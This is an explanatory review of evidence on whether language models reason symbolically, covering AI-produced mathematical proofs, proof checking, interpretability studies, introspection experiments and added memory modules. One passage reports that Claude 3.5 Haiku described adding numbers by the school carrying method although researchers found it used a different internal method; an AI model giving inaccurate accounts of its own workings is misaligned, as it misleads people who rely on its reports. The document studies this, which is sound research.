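Four leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, did well on the simplest problems, but their scores fell towards zero as complexity rose. Arithmetic errors were only part of the cause. On one type of problem, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65 per cent of its written reasoning on calculation at the easiest level and less than 40 per cent at the hardest, where it guessed more. Its remaining calculations became more accurate, so it was able to apply the rule but often stopped doing so.

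The researchers then trained a model with seven billion weights by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems at a time. This helped most with exploratory extension. On a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on two methods separately rarely enabled the model to combine them, and its scores on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero.

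These results fit Park's view that statistical learning extends familiar patterns more readily than it produces new strategies. But they come from a small model with little training, and the multiplication experiments showed how much a change in training can matter. Larger systems soon did far better on much harder mathematics.

### Research mathematics

By early 2026 mathematicians were testing models on problems from their own research. In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten such problems, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Each problem required a complete argument in a specialised field, unlike competition questions with short answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. At least a couple of the problems had been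 open for years before the experts who set them found solutions.

Tests of symbolic reasoning normally use problems with known answers, but AI has also been tried on open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that claim new results on such problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI chose which results to publish, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one of the problems, about one attempt in eleven led to a published result.

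Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version that a computer could check. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had appeared without full verification. The unchecked manuscripts are not established results until experts have read them.

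A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from a well-known list. It had found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

### What a proof checker establishes

Most of the computer-checked results use Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, accepted axioms and results already proved. The word "sorry" marks a missing step. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results on long-open problems contained no "sorry", so the proofs had no declared gaps.

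A successful check gives very strong assurance, but only about the statement as written in Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The checker would accept a very short proof, because every even number above two is one plus another odd number. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove anything about real primes.

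People therefore have to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Five physicists did this for OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four known fundamental forces. The claim is only about whether the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of a famous problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists were satisfied that the Lean statement matched that half, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

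A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the written proof did not match the one a computer had checked in Lean. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the result may be sound despite the mismatch.

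A proof checker such as Lean also can't show how a proof was found, including how many attempts failed, what people contributed or which earlier work the model drew on. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried unsuccessfully before the August release. Lean can't settle disputes over a proof's origins either. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes announcement led to such a dispute, in which OpenAI denied all the allegations.

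### Vast data and free trials

Park writes that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habituation alone would be "nearly impossible". Yet he attributes the models' success in mathematics to their vast training data, to trials in which failure does no harm, and to gradient descent, which calculates a separate correction for every weight. He says no organism would have the resources for that calculation. Trial and error helps most in formal mathematics, where the model can propose steps and a checker can reject the bad ones with little computation.

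A model that makes frequent mistakes can still produce a valid proof of a million lines if a checker checks each step immediately and the model can retry the steps it gets wrong. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Without a checker, it would produce a flawless proof about once in 23,000 attempts. With one, it would need only about 1,010 tries at single steps to finish the proof.

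Trial and error during training is different from trial and error while solving a particular problem. The Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, however, nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. Choosing the best of thousands of attempts at each problem therefore does not explain those results. The model may still have tested many ideas within its three hours, and its training may have included millions of scored attempts at other problems.

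Results that have not been formalized in Lean would be the best evidence that a model can reason reliably without a checker to reject its errors, but they are also the most likely to be wrong. If experts confirmed a large share of them, the case that the model succeeds because a checker filters out its errors would be much weaker.

Previously unsolved problems provide a different test of whether training data explains a model's success, because their answers could not have been in that data. Related methods could have been, and they may matter a great deal. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

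A more famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But Alpöge is an expert, and the formal proof doesn't show which ideas were his and which were Claude's. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft of a rival proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Nothing reported suggests that Claude had access to it, but the case is less clear evidence of AI reasoning than a proof by a model working alone on a problem nobody was close to solving.

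Park's explanation, read strictly, is that a model succeeds by adapting a close match from its training data, which is hard to believe of a proof that experts had failed to find for decades. A looser reading is that the model has learned general methods from the data and applies them to new objects. This is more plausible, but accepting it means accepting most of the claim that the model reasons symbolically, because symbolic reasoning here means applying a method regardless of the particular objects. Vast data and easily repeated trials would then explain how the model acquired this ability, but would not show that the model lacks it.

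Park could still argue that the models have learned many specialised patterns that together look like a general method. Evidence about circuits inside the networks is relevant to that possibility. He could also point out that outsiders know little about these systems. OpenAI did not name the model behind the October results or publish its prompts, so outsiders cannot say with confidence what tools or additional memory it used. This limits how strongly the results support the view that statistical learning alone is enough.

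Alternatively, he could set a higher standard and require a model to invent a new kind of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. Mathematicians have only begun to study whether Alpöge's proof contains either. But this higher standard would exclude most human mathematicians, who have explicit memory but spend much of their time applying methods that others invented.

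The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, would be a harder test of the explanation based on data. Witten believes that no earlier work provides starting points like Balaban's, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

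## What has been found inside trained networks

A model can give the same right answer by following a rule or by relying on learned associations. In "lamp fish lamp, tree sock …", the first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the missing word is "tree". If they had been "lamp fish fish", the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "sock".

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on puzzles like this. In some training sets, half the words always played A and the other half always played B, so a network could solve every puzzle by learning the two lists, without tracking which words were repeated. In other sets, any word could play either part. Both kinds of network solved nearly all new puzzles of the type they had trained on. The researchers then swapped the two lists. With a vocabulary of only 100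 words, the networks trained on fixed lists now failed, while the others still succeeded.

The swap exposed the shortcut because Li and Webb had planted it and knew what to look for. Nobody knows all the shortcuts available in trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so a commercial model might pass every test anyone has thought of and still be using one. Some researchers therefore examine the network itself.

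### Reading activity and changing it

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. If a probe can identify whether a puzzle is ABA or ABB from the activations in one layer, that layer contains the information. But the model may not use it, just as a doctor's handwriting may reveal that she is left-handed without affecting her diagnosis.

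Researchers test whether the information matters by changing it. In activation patching, they run the model on two texts and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, the copied activity helps to cause the answer. In ablation, they switch off part of the network and see what the network can no longer do. Ablation resembles a lesion study of a brain, except that researchers can choose exactly what to remove and put it back afterwards. They also need a comparison, because removing enough of any network will break it.

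### From words to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used these methods in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* to study Llama3-70B, a general language model, as it solved puzzles it had not been specially trained for. Each puzzle had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen words. The model got 95 per cent right. Gary Marcus and colleagues had used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that infants can learn abstract rules.

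Each layer of a transformer runs attention many times in parallel, and each of these units, called a head, has its own trained matrices. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last word of each example with the two before it. If it matches the first word they label it A, and if it matches the second they label it B.
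2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads look at the labels that ended the earlier examples and predict the label that should come next.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the word in the unfinished example that has this label, and the model gives that word as its answer.

The last step resembles the way a computer program uses a variable's name to fetch its current value.

The patching experiment could separate labels from words because of a neat choice of texts. Shortened to one example each, they look like this:

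| Text | Pattern | Right answer | Label of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp fish lamp, tree sock … | ABA | tree | A |
| fish lamp lamp, sock tree … | ABB | tree | B |

The correct answer to both texts is "tree". If the copied activity stood for a particular word, moving it from the second text to the first should make no difference. If it stood for the label B, the model should shift towards "sock", which is wrong for both texts. When the researchers patched the first two groups of heads, the model shifted towards the answer expected if the activity stood for a label.

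Ablation gave the clearest effect. As the researchers switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost every head to cause the same drop.

The labels were not perfectly abstract, since the activity in the first two groups also partly reflected the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects how well models reason about it, as it does with people. The patching results come from only 20 puzzles, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its errors.

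Other evidence suggests that models can represent an operation separately from the item it applies to. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then suppressed the activity that represented "opposite" and inserted activity for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. However, they had to insert the new activity at six times its normal strength, which pushed the network well outside its usual range.

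### Why some networks learn the rule

Llama's training data is too large and varied to show what led to its circuit. Li and Webb could vary the data because they trained their networks from scratch. To test whether a network relied on a representation of the rule, they calculated the average difference in its activity between ABA and ABB examples and added this difference at the third word. They then counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

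| What the researchers varied | Less varied data | Answers switched | More varied data | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training puzzles | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words tied to one part | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The networks with 100 words and two rules already solved new puzzles when Li and Webb took this measurement, so the networks had found another method that worked. Their switching rate rose sharply with much longer training, although their scores had little room to improve. This resembles the grokking that Wang and colleagues saw with two-hop facts, except that here the change barely showed in the answers. A low switching rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because a network might represent the rule in a form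 that this intervention misses.

Attention was not necessary. A plain network without it, which received all five words at once in fixed positions, switched its answers 100 per cent of the time in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its top score, twice as many as a transformer. It had no stored keys and values to look up, so it lacked anything like the fast memory that a transformer's context provides. The result is evidence against the view that handling variables depends on a special kind of memory, though a five-word puzzle is a very simple test.

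Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, the first part of Llama's circuit, but not the other two groups. Instead, the transformers kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate A and B positions within one vector, and the rule determined which position the output layer read. Li and Webb suspect that the full circuit needs a greater variety of rules.

### Keeping track of changes

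The parts of these puzzles stay fixed, but many problems require a model to update a situation repeatedly, as with the five books whose positions someone keeps swapping. In theory, a transformer could process a limited number of swaps in one pass by combining them in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, tested whether models learn this method through training.

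Researchers trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every step without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers then changed the first rearrangement, which made the final answer wrong, and restored the models' original internal activity for part of the sequence, one layer at a time. This showed how far along the sequence information about the first rearrangement had moved by each layer.

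In some models it moved as the pairing method predicts, with each layer's result covering a stretch twice as long as the previous layer's. Probe results were consistent with this, as deeper layers contained the right arrangement for exponentially longer sequences.

Other models took a shortcut in their early layers, counting the swaps to find whether the total was even or odd, as with the lamp and its switch. Each order of the books can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number, so this rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five books. The models then used something like the pairing method to choose among the remaining orders.

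The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Models using either method were perfectly accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. Those that used the shortcut generally failed at shorter lengths, though they could still distinguish odd arrangements from even ones after they stopped getting the exact arrangement right.

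On sequences no longer than those in training, these models kept track without written steps, as Park's proposed test requires, using only weights learned by gradient descent. But they were trained on about 900,000 sequences of one narrow task, and Park has a much more general ability in mind. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method to follow events in a story.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

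The best evidence for Park's picture comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They expected to find either a general procedure or a store of memorised answers, but found neither.

About 200 neurons (feed-forward units) in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the models' performance. Each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. If other neurons raised the probability of numbers that end in 8 and numbers below 165, 158 would get the largest combined increase. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics",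 a collection of rough rules that each help with some problems.

Their ablations supported this account. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because several types of neuron contribute to each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy almost to zero. Removing them had this effect from early in training, so the rough rules were not a temporary stage before a better method.

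Two features of the study limit how far this result extends. The researchers chose which patterns to look for, and counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by at least 60 per cent. The models also processed numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, so 226 was not split into 2, 2 and 6. This makes the column method taught in schools difficult to apply. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

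Llama3-70B, one of the four models, is also where Yang and colleagues found the circuit for variables. The same network therefore handles variables in one task and uses a collection of rough rules in another. Park's suspicion about specialised patterns seems right for quick arithmetic in these models, but it can't be true of everything gradient descent produces.

Some of the partial rules are quite abstract. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other applied the exact rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, whatever the other digits are. Together, the two processes gave 95.

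The model used the same rule in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the rule helped it predict that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995, because 1959 plus 36 ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the rule with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. A learned association that applies to sums, star tables and journal volumes has much of the generality that people expect of a symbolic rule, though it supplies only one digit of the answer.

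### Choosing the last word first

Most of the evidence about planning concerns what a model does before it writes. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could improvise each line of a rhyming poem and look for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. When they gave it a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

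Activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This activity also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, activity for "rabbit" made the model more likely to write "like a", which sets up a comparison with an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases, often rebuilding the whole line to fit it. In the poem they examined most closely, changing the same activity at any other point had no effect. This is good evidence that the model had chosen a goal and was selecting earlier words to reach it, which is planning on a very small scale.

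The researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may sometimes improvise, or their method may have missed some plans. The researchers studied a simplified copy of the network made of more readable parts, then checked their conclusions on the original. They say this gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The poems therefore show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a line, but not how often it does so or whether it plans anything longer.

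### Using stored experience to find a way

Planning a route in an unfamiliar place relies more on memory. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in simulated environments. During testing, its weights stayed fixed, and before each decision its context contained a record of an exploratory walk through a new environment. In an open grid of 25 squares, it performed almost optimally once the record included a single visit to the reward. It took shortcuts in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for an agent that moved at random.

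Fang and Rajan found that the network had arranged its memories into something like a map, instead of using the obvious method they had looked for, which is to trace a path from the current square to the goal. By the second layer, a probe could recover each square's position and the direction of the goal. When the researchers kept the second layer from using memories of places near the agent or near the goal, the network's decisions got worse. Blocking memories of the squares in between made little difference. The network seems to have calculated a direction and moved that way, which works because the grid is open.

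This would fail in a branching maze, where the network learned a different method. The test maze had 127 positions. The best move was to take a branch towards the reward at six of them, to stay put at the reward itself, and to go back towards the entrance everywhere else. As the network processed its record, it marked its memories of positions on the route from the entrance to the reward. To choose a move, it checked whether its memories of the current position were marked. If they were, it took the branch they indicated, and otherwise it headed back.

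The stored entries therefore contained conclusions as well as events. This partly supports Park, because the network planned by using particular past experiences, and Fang and Rajan compare its context to episodic memory. But the network learned how to organise and use those experiences through gradient descent, and the researchers did not add a separate memory store. As in the simulated mazes of Lampinen and colleagues, the network could behave flexibly because the episodes were in its context. Here the episodes were easy to supply, since the whole walk fitted in the context and training had shown the network the best move in thousands of similar places.

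### Noticing an inserted thought

Some of a model's statements about itself are clearly just learned phrases, as Park suspects. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they had found a different method inside it.

Jack Lindsey, who led that study, then looked for cases where a model's report does depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he obtained a pattern for a concept by recording a model's activity on a text involving the concept and subtracting its activity on a similar text without it. He told the model that someone might insert a thought into its activations, inserted the pattern in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

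In one trial he inserted the pattern for text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it had detected an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and insertion strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. The commercial models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20 per cent.

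The timing of the replies matters as much as the rate. The model reported the insertion before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the insertion from its own text. The yes-or-no question also rules out the simpler explanation that the pattern only made related words more likely, because nothing about the concept of "shouting" makes the answer "yes, I notice something" more likely. Even so, Lindsey says that he has not directly shown that the model forms a representation of its own state, and that other details of its replies may be invented.

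*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and suggests that detecting a change and identifying it are separate abilities. The models could often detect that something unusual had happened without reliably identifying it, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect the insertion than to name it correctly. People have a comparable experience called the feeling of knowing, the sense that they know something they cannot currently recall.

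Another experiment comes closer to the source-tracking that Park wants. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked about it, and the model said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It evidently used a trace of its earlier activity to determine whether the word was its own. The insertion gave it a false record, much as activating chosen cells in the dentate gyrus gave animals false memories.

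Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when a model answered in the assistant role it had learned in later training. They conclude that this training brings out most of the ability. Park is therefore probably right that such reports come from training, but the reports still carry information about a model's internal state if they change when that state changes.

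These experiments measure monitoring much more than control. The inserted patterns are also artificial, and a model that detects one in five of them may still miss an ordinary mistake in its reasoning. The calibration tests and delegation games are better evidence about everyday uncertainty because they use errors that models make naturally.

### What "cannot arise" can still mean

Llama3-70B meets the definition of symbolic reasoning for the patterns ABA and ABB. The words were random, the circuit came from ordinary training, and the ability disappeared without the circuit. Park's argument that gradual, error-driven learning cannot produce variables applies to simple rules as much as to complicated ones. He could object that these patterns are common in text and too simple to count, but he would then need a new reason why training can produce simple rules but not more complex ones.

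The arithmetic results are a reason to be cautious about generalizing from this success. Training seems to produce whatever method works on its data, and a network that can represent variables may not do so where rough rules are good enough. We can therefore infer little from a circuit found in one task about how the same model handles another, and even less about the models that produced the recent mathematical proofs, which outsiders can't examine.

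The planning results do not address most of Park's claim. Choosing a rhyme one line ahead and finding a reward in a small maze both involve working towards a goal, but both take place within a single context, and neither requires a model to revise a plan over weeks. All these methods examine a network's activity while it processes one text, and that activity disappears afterwards. If a model did keep a plan going for a year, much of the plan would have to be stored outside that activity between sessions, where neither a probe nor a patch would find it.

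## What happens when a separate memory is added

If language models lack long-term planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning because they have no explicit memory, adding one should improve all three. It should also help more than spending the same resources on a bigger network, a longer context or more computation. A fair test has to keep the model the same and change only its memory, and few experiments do this.

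Other researchers share Park's view that memory is a missing part. Pink and colleagues argue in *Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) that agents need episodic memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues score long-term memory storage separately in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). But one could accept both views and still reject the necessity claim. A separate score treats memory as one ability among several, which leaves open whether a system could reason well without remembering anything.

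### Notes and searchable text

The simplest memory is a store of text outside the model, such as a database for retrieval-augmented generation or a file of notes that an agent writes as it works. The model's weights stay the same, and it processes the retrieved text like anything else in its context.

These systems differ most in how they forget. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) describes NornicDB, a database that gives episodic memories a half-life of 7 days and semantic memories a half-life of 69 days. At the semantic rate, a fact that nobody looked up for a year would keep about 3 per cent of its original strength. Another system, Hindsight, keeps everything for ever.

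Roynard objects that facts do not become less true with age. If a supplier changes its phone number, the system should mark the old number as replaced, even if someone used it yesterday. It should keep the supplier's unchanged address at full strength, even if nobody has needed it for years.

Current systems seem to handle such changes badly. Roynard cites results from BEAM, a benchmark that tested memory systems on histories of 10 million tokens, far more than an ordinary context holds. The systems scored below 0.05 out of 1 at resolving contradictions and between 0.26 and 0.39 at updating stored information, although the best one scored 64 per cent overall. Roynard concludes that the rules for updating a store matter more than the quality of the search. The scores alone can't establish this, because a system would also fail to resolve a contradiction if its search missed one of the conflicting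 statements.

The low scores support Park's complaint that outdated information is hard to find and correct in a text store. But Roynard addresses this with explicit rules for replacing old entries, which a programmer could add without sparse codes or Hebbian learning.

### Is a store of text explicit memory?

Park compares retrieval to a hard drive that never reorganises its contents. The comparison fits simple memory stores but not every system. Roynard describes a Google agent that uses a language model to review its notes every 30 minutes and draw new conclusions from them.

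Park's main objection is that retrieval systems must immediately select what to keep, whereas a memory modelled on the hippocampus would store everything first and evaluate its usefulness later. A text store could do the same by keeping a full log and summarising it once the important parts become clear. The main obstacles would be storage costs and the difficulty of searching a very long log.

His objection to storing memories as text is harder to answer. A device that sees and hears continuously would have to describe everything in words, store the descriptions and retrieve the right ones in time for split-second decisions, which he thinks would take too much computation. This problem matters for a robot, but much less for a model that writes a book or manages a software project, because most of its material is already text.

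An external store can also hold vectors or graphs instead of text. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in language models, calls all such stores explicit memory. Park uses the term more narrowly, so some of the disagreement is only about what the term means.

His objection about metacognition was that a model cannot know what its database contains until a search brings it up. *Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that addresses this by giving the model an overview of its saved entries before each decision. Every memory also has a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that the agent has repeatedly confirmed. The model can therefore see what it has recorded and how far to trust it, though it may not assign or use the ratings well.

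Like explicit memory, a written note stores information after one exposure and allows deliberate recall. An amnesic woman who writes down an appointment will keep it only if she remembers to check her diary. Ordinary memory is often better, because seeing the dentist's street may remind someone of the appointment without a deliberate search. A store that automatically searches for text related to the current situation can provide some of this advantage. Since Park accepts that operations matter and materials do not, he needs to identify something that such a store cannot do. The oracle retrieval experiments of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it can support flexible use of facts, at least when something else finds the right document.

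### Memories that change as the model reads

Some researchers have built memory into the network itself, in modules whose contents change during use. Park compares several of these with his requirements, including Memoria, which he designed with a colleague. He credits each with some of the features he wants:

| Module | Strengths | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|
| Larimar | Updates quickly and learns rapidly, with the hippocampus as its inspiration | None specified |
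| MemoryLLM | Separates changeable parameters from fixed ones | None specified |
| Memoria | Updates without using prediction error, retrieves by association, and forgets according to usefulness | Stores dense vectors, and uses associations only for retrieval |
| Titans | Has associative memory and a way to forget, and uses surprise to decide how strongly to store something | Updates depend on error, and forgetting does not protect useful memories |

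Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited stretch of text with a small neural network that acts as a longer-term memory. Titans changes the weights of this small network as it reads:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here M is the memory, x is the new input and ℓ is the memory's error on that input. Behrouz and colleagues call the slope ∇ℓ "surprise", because unexpected inputs make it larger. The factor θ sets the step size. The factor η carries part of the previous update forward, because people tend to remember both a surprising event and what happened just after it. Both factors depend on the input, and another mechanism gradually weakens old content. To read the memory, the model passes a query through the small network.

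Suppose the memory is a single number that is currently 0 and should be 1, and ℓ is half the squared error, so its slope is −1. If θ is 0.5 and nothing carries over from earlier steps, one exposure moves the memory to 0.5 and a second moves it to 0.75. If θ is 1, the first exposure stores the value exactly.

The example shows that dependence on error and gradual learning, which Park groups together as signs of implicit memory, need not occur together. A memory that depends on error can still learn something at once if the step is large enough. But it learns nothing new from an expected event, because the slope is zero when the memory already gives the right value.

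Park points out that Titans does not meet the requirement that updates be independent of error. So if a model with this module managed a year-long project, the result would support the view that statistical learning is sufficient, because gradient descent would have both trained the model and written its memories.

Nobody has shown that adding a separate memory gives AI long-term planning, metacognition or symbolic reasoning. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans, a model with such a memory, outperformed transformers with the same context window and was competitive with transformers that could attend to the whole text. It also found isolated facts in texts of more than two million tokens. But the tests covered skills such as predicting text, common-sense reasoning and recall, not long projects or judgements about the model's own knowledge. The results are also hard to check because the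 original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, according to *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent attempt to rebuild the system.

The contents of such a memory may not last, either. *ATLAS* (2025) presents a related module that measures surprise over a stretch of text, and explains that typically nothing the module has learned carries over to a new text once the system clears the memory. In that respect, these modules are more like a very large working memory than a record of past experience.

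### A lookup table trained with the network

The most carefully controlled comparison involves a much simpler memory. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at DeepSeek and Peking University argue that transformers waste several layers working out familiar phrases, such as multi-word names, that they could look up instead. The researchers therefore added a lookup table called Engram.

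For each token, the program takes the last few tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns these tokens into row numbers in several large tables, where each row contains a vector. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, and the same words can mean different things in different texts. The network therefore compares the retrieved vector with its current activity and calculates how much of the vector to let through, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). This number is called a gate.

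Cheng and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models that used the same amount of computation per token. Both contained experts, specialised subnetworks of which only a few run for each token. The second had fewer experts and used the freed parameters for the table.

| Test | Gain with Engram (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 3.4 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 5.0 |
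| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 3.0 |
| Finding several facts in a long text | 12.8 (from 84.2 to 97.0) |
| Tracking variables in a long text | 12.0 (from 77.0 to 89.0) |

Engram lacks most of what Park requires of a memory, although it improves reasoning more than knowledge, which seems to support his argument. Park does not discuss Engram. Gradient descent fills its table during training, and the table then stays fixed, so Engram cannot store anything new during use. It reads only a few rows at a time, which resembles sparse indexing, but it cannot complete a phrase from a fragment, because changing one token leads to different rows.

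Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the early layers no longer having to piece together common phrases, which leaves more layers for difficult steps and lets attention focus on distant parts of the text. The added memory is a store of fixed associations, much closer to habit than to recollection, yet it helped the model reason. An improvement after adding memory therefore does not by itself show that the model lacked explicit memory.

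The size of the table mattered too. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the researchers varied how the parameters left idle for any given token were split between experts and the table. The loss was lowest when the table received about 20 per cent of them, at 1.7109 compared with 1.7248 without a table, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.4 per cent. The advantage disappeared when the table received about 60 per cent, which left the network too few experts to compute with what it retrieved.

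### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The most striking difference between two versions of the same system comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores higher by using fewer actions. The non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the test, keeps some of the games private so that developers cannot train on them.

The software that connects a model to the games, called a harness, also determines what the model can see of its earlier work. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the model with two harnesses, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

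| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best results for each harness and come from different effort settings. Matching the settings hardly changes the gap, which is 36 points at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences between settings may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is much too large and consistent to be chance.

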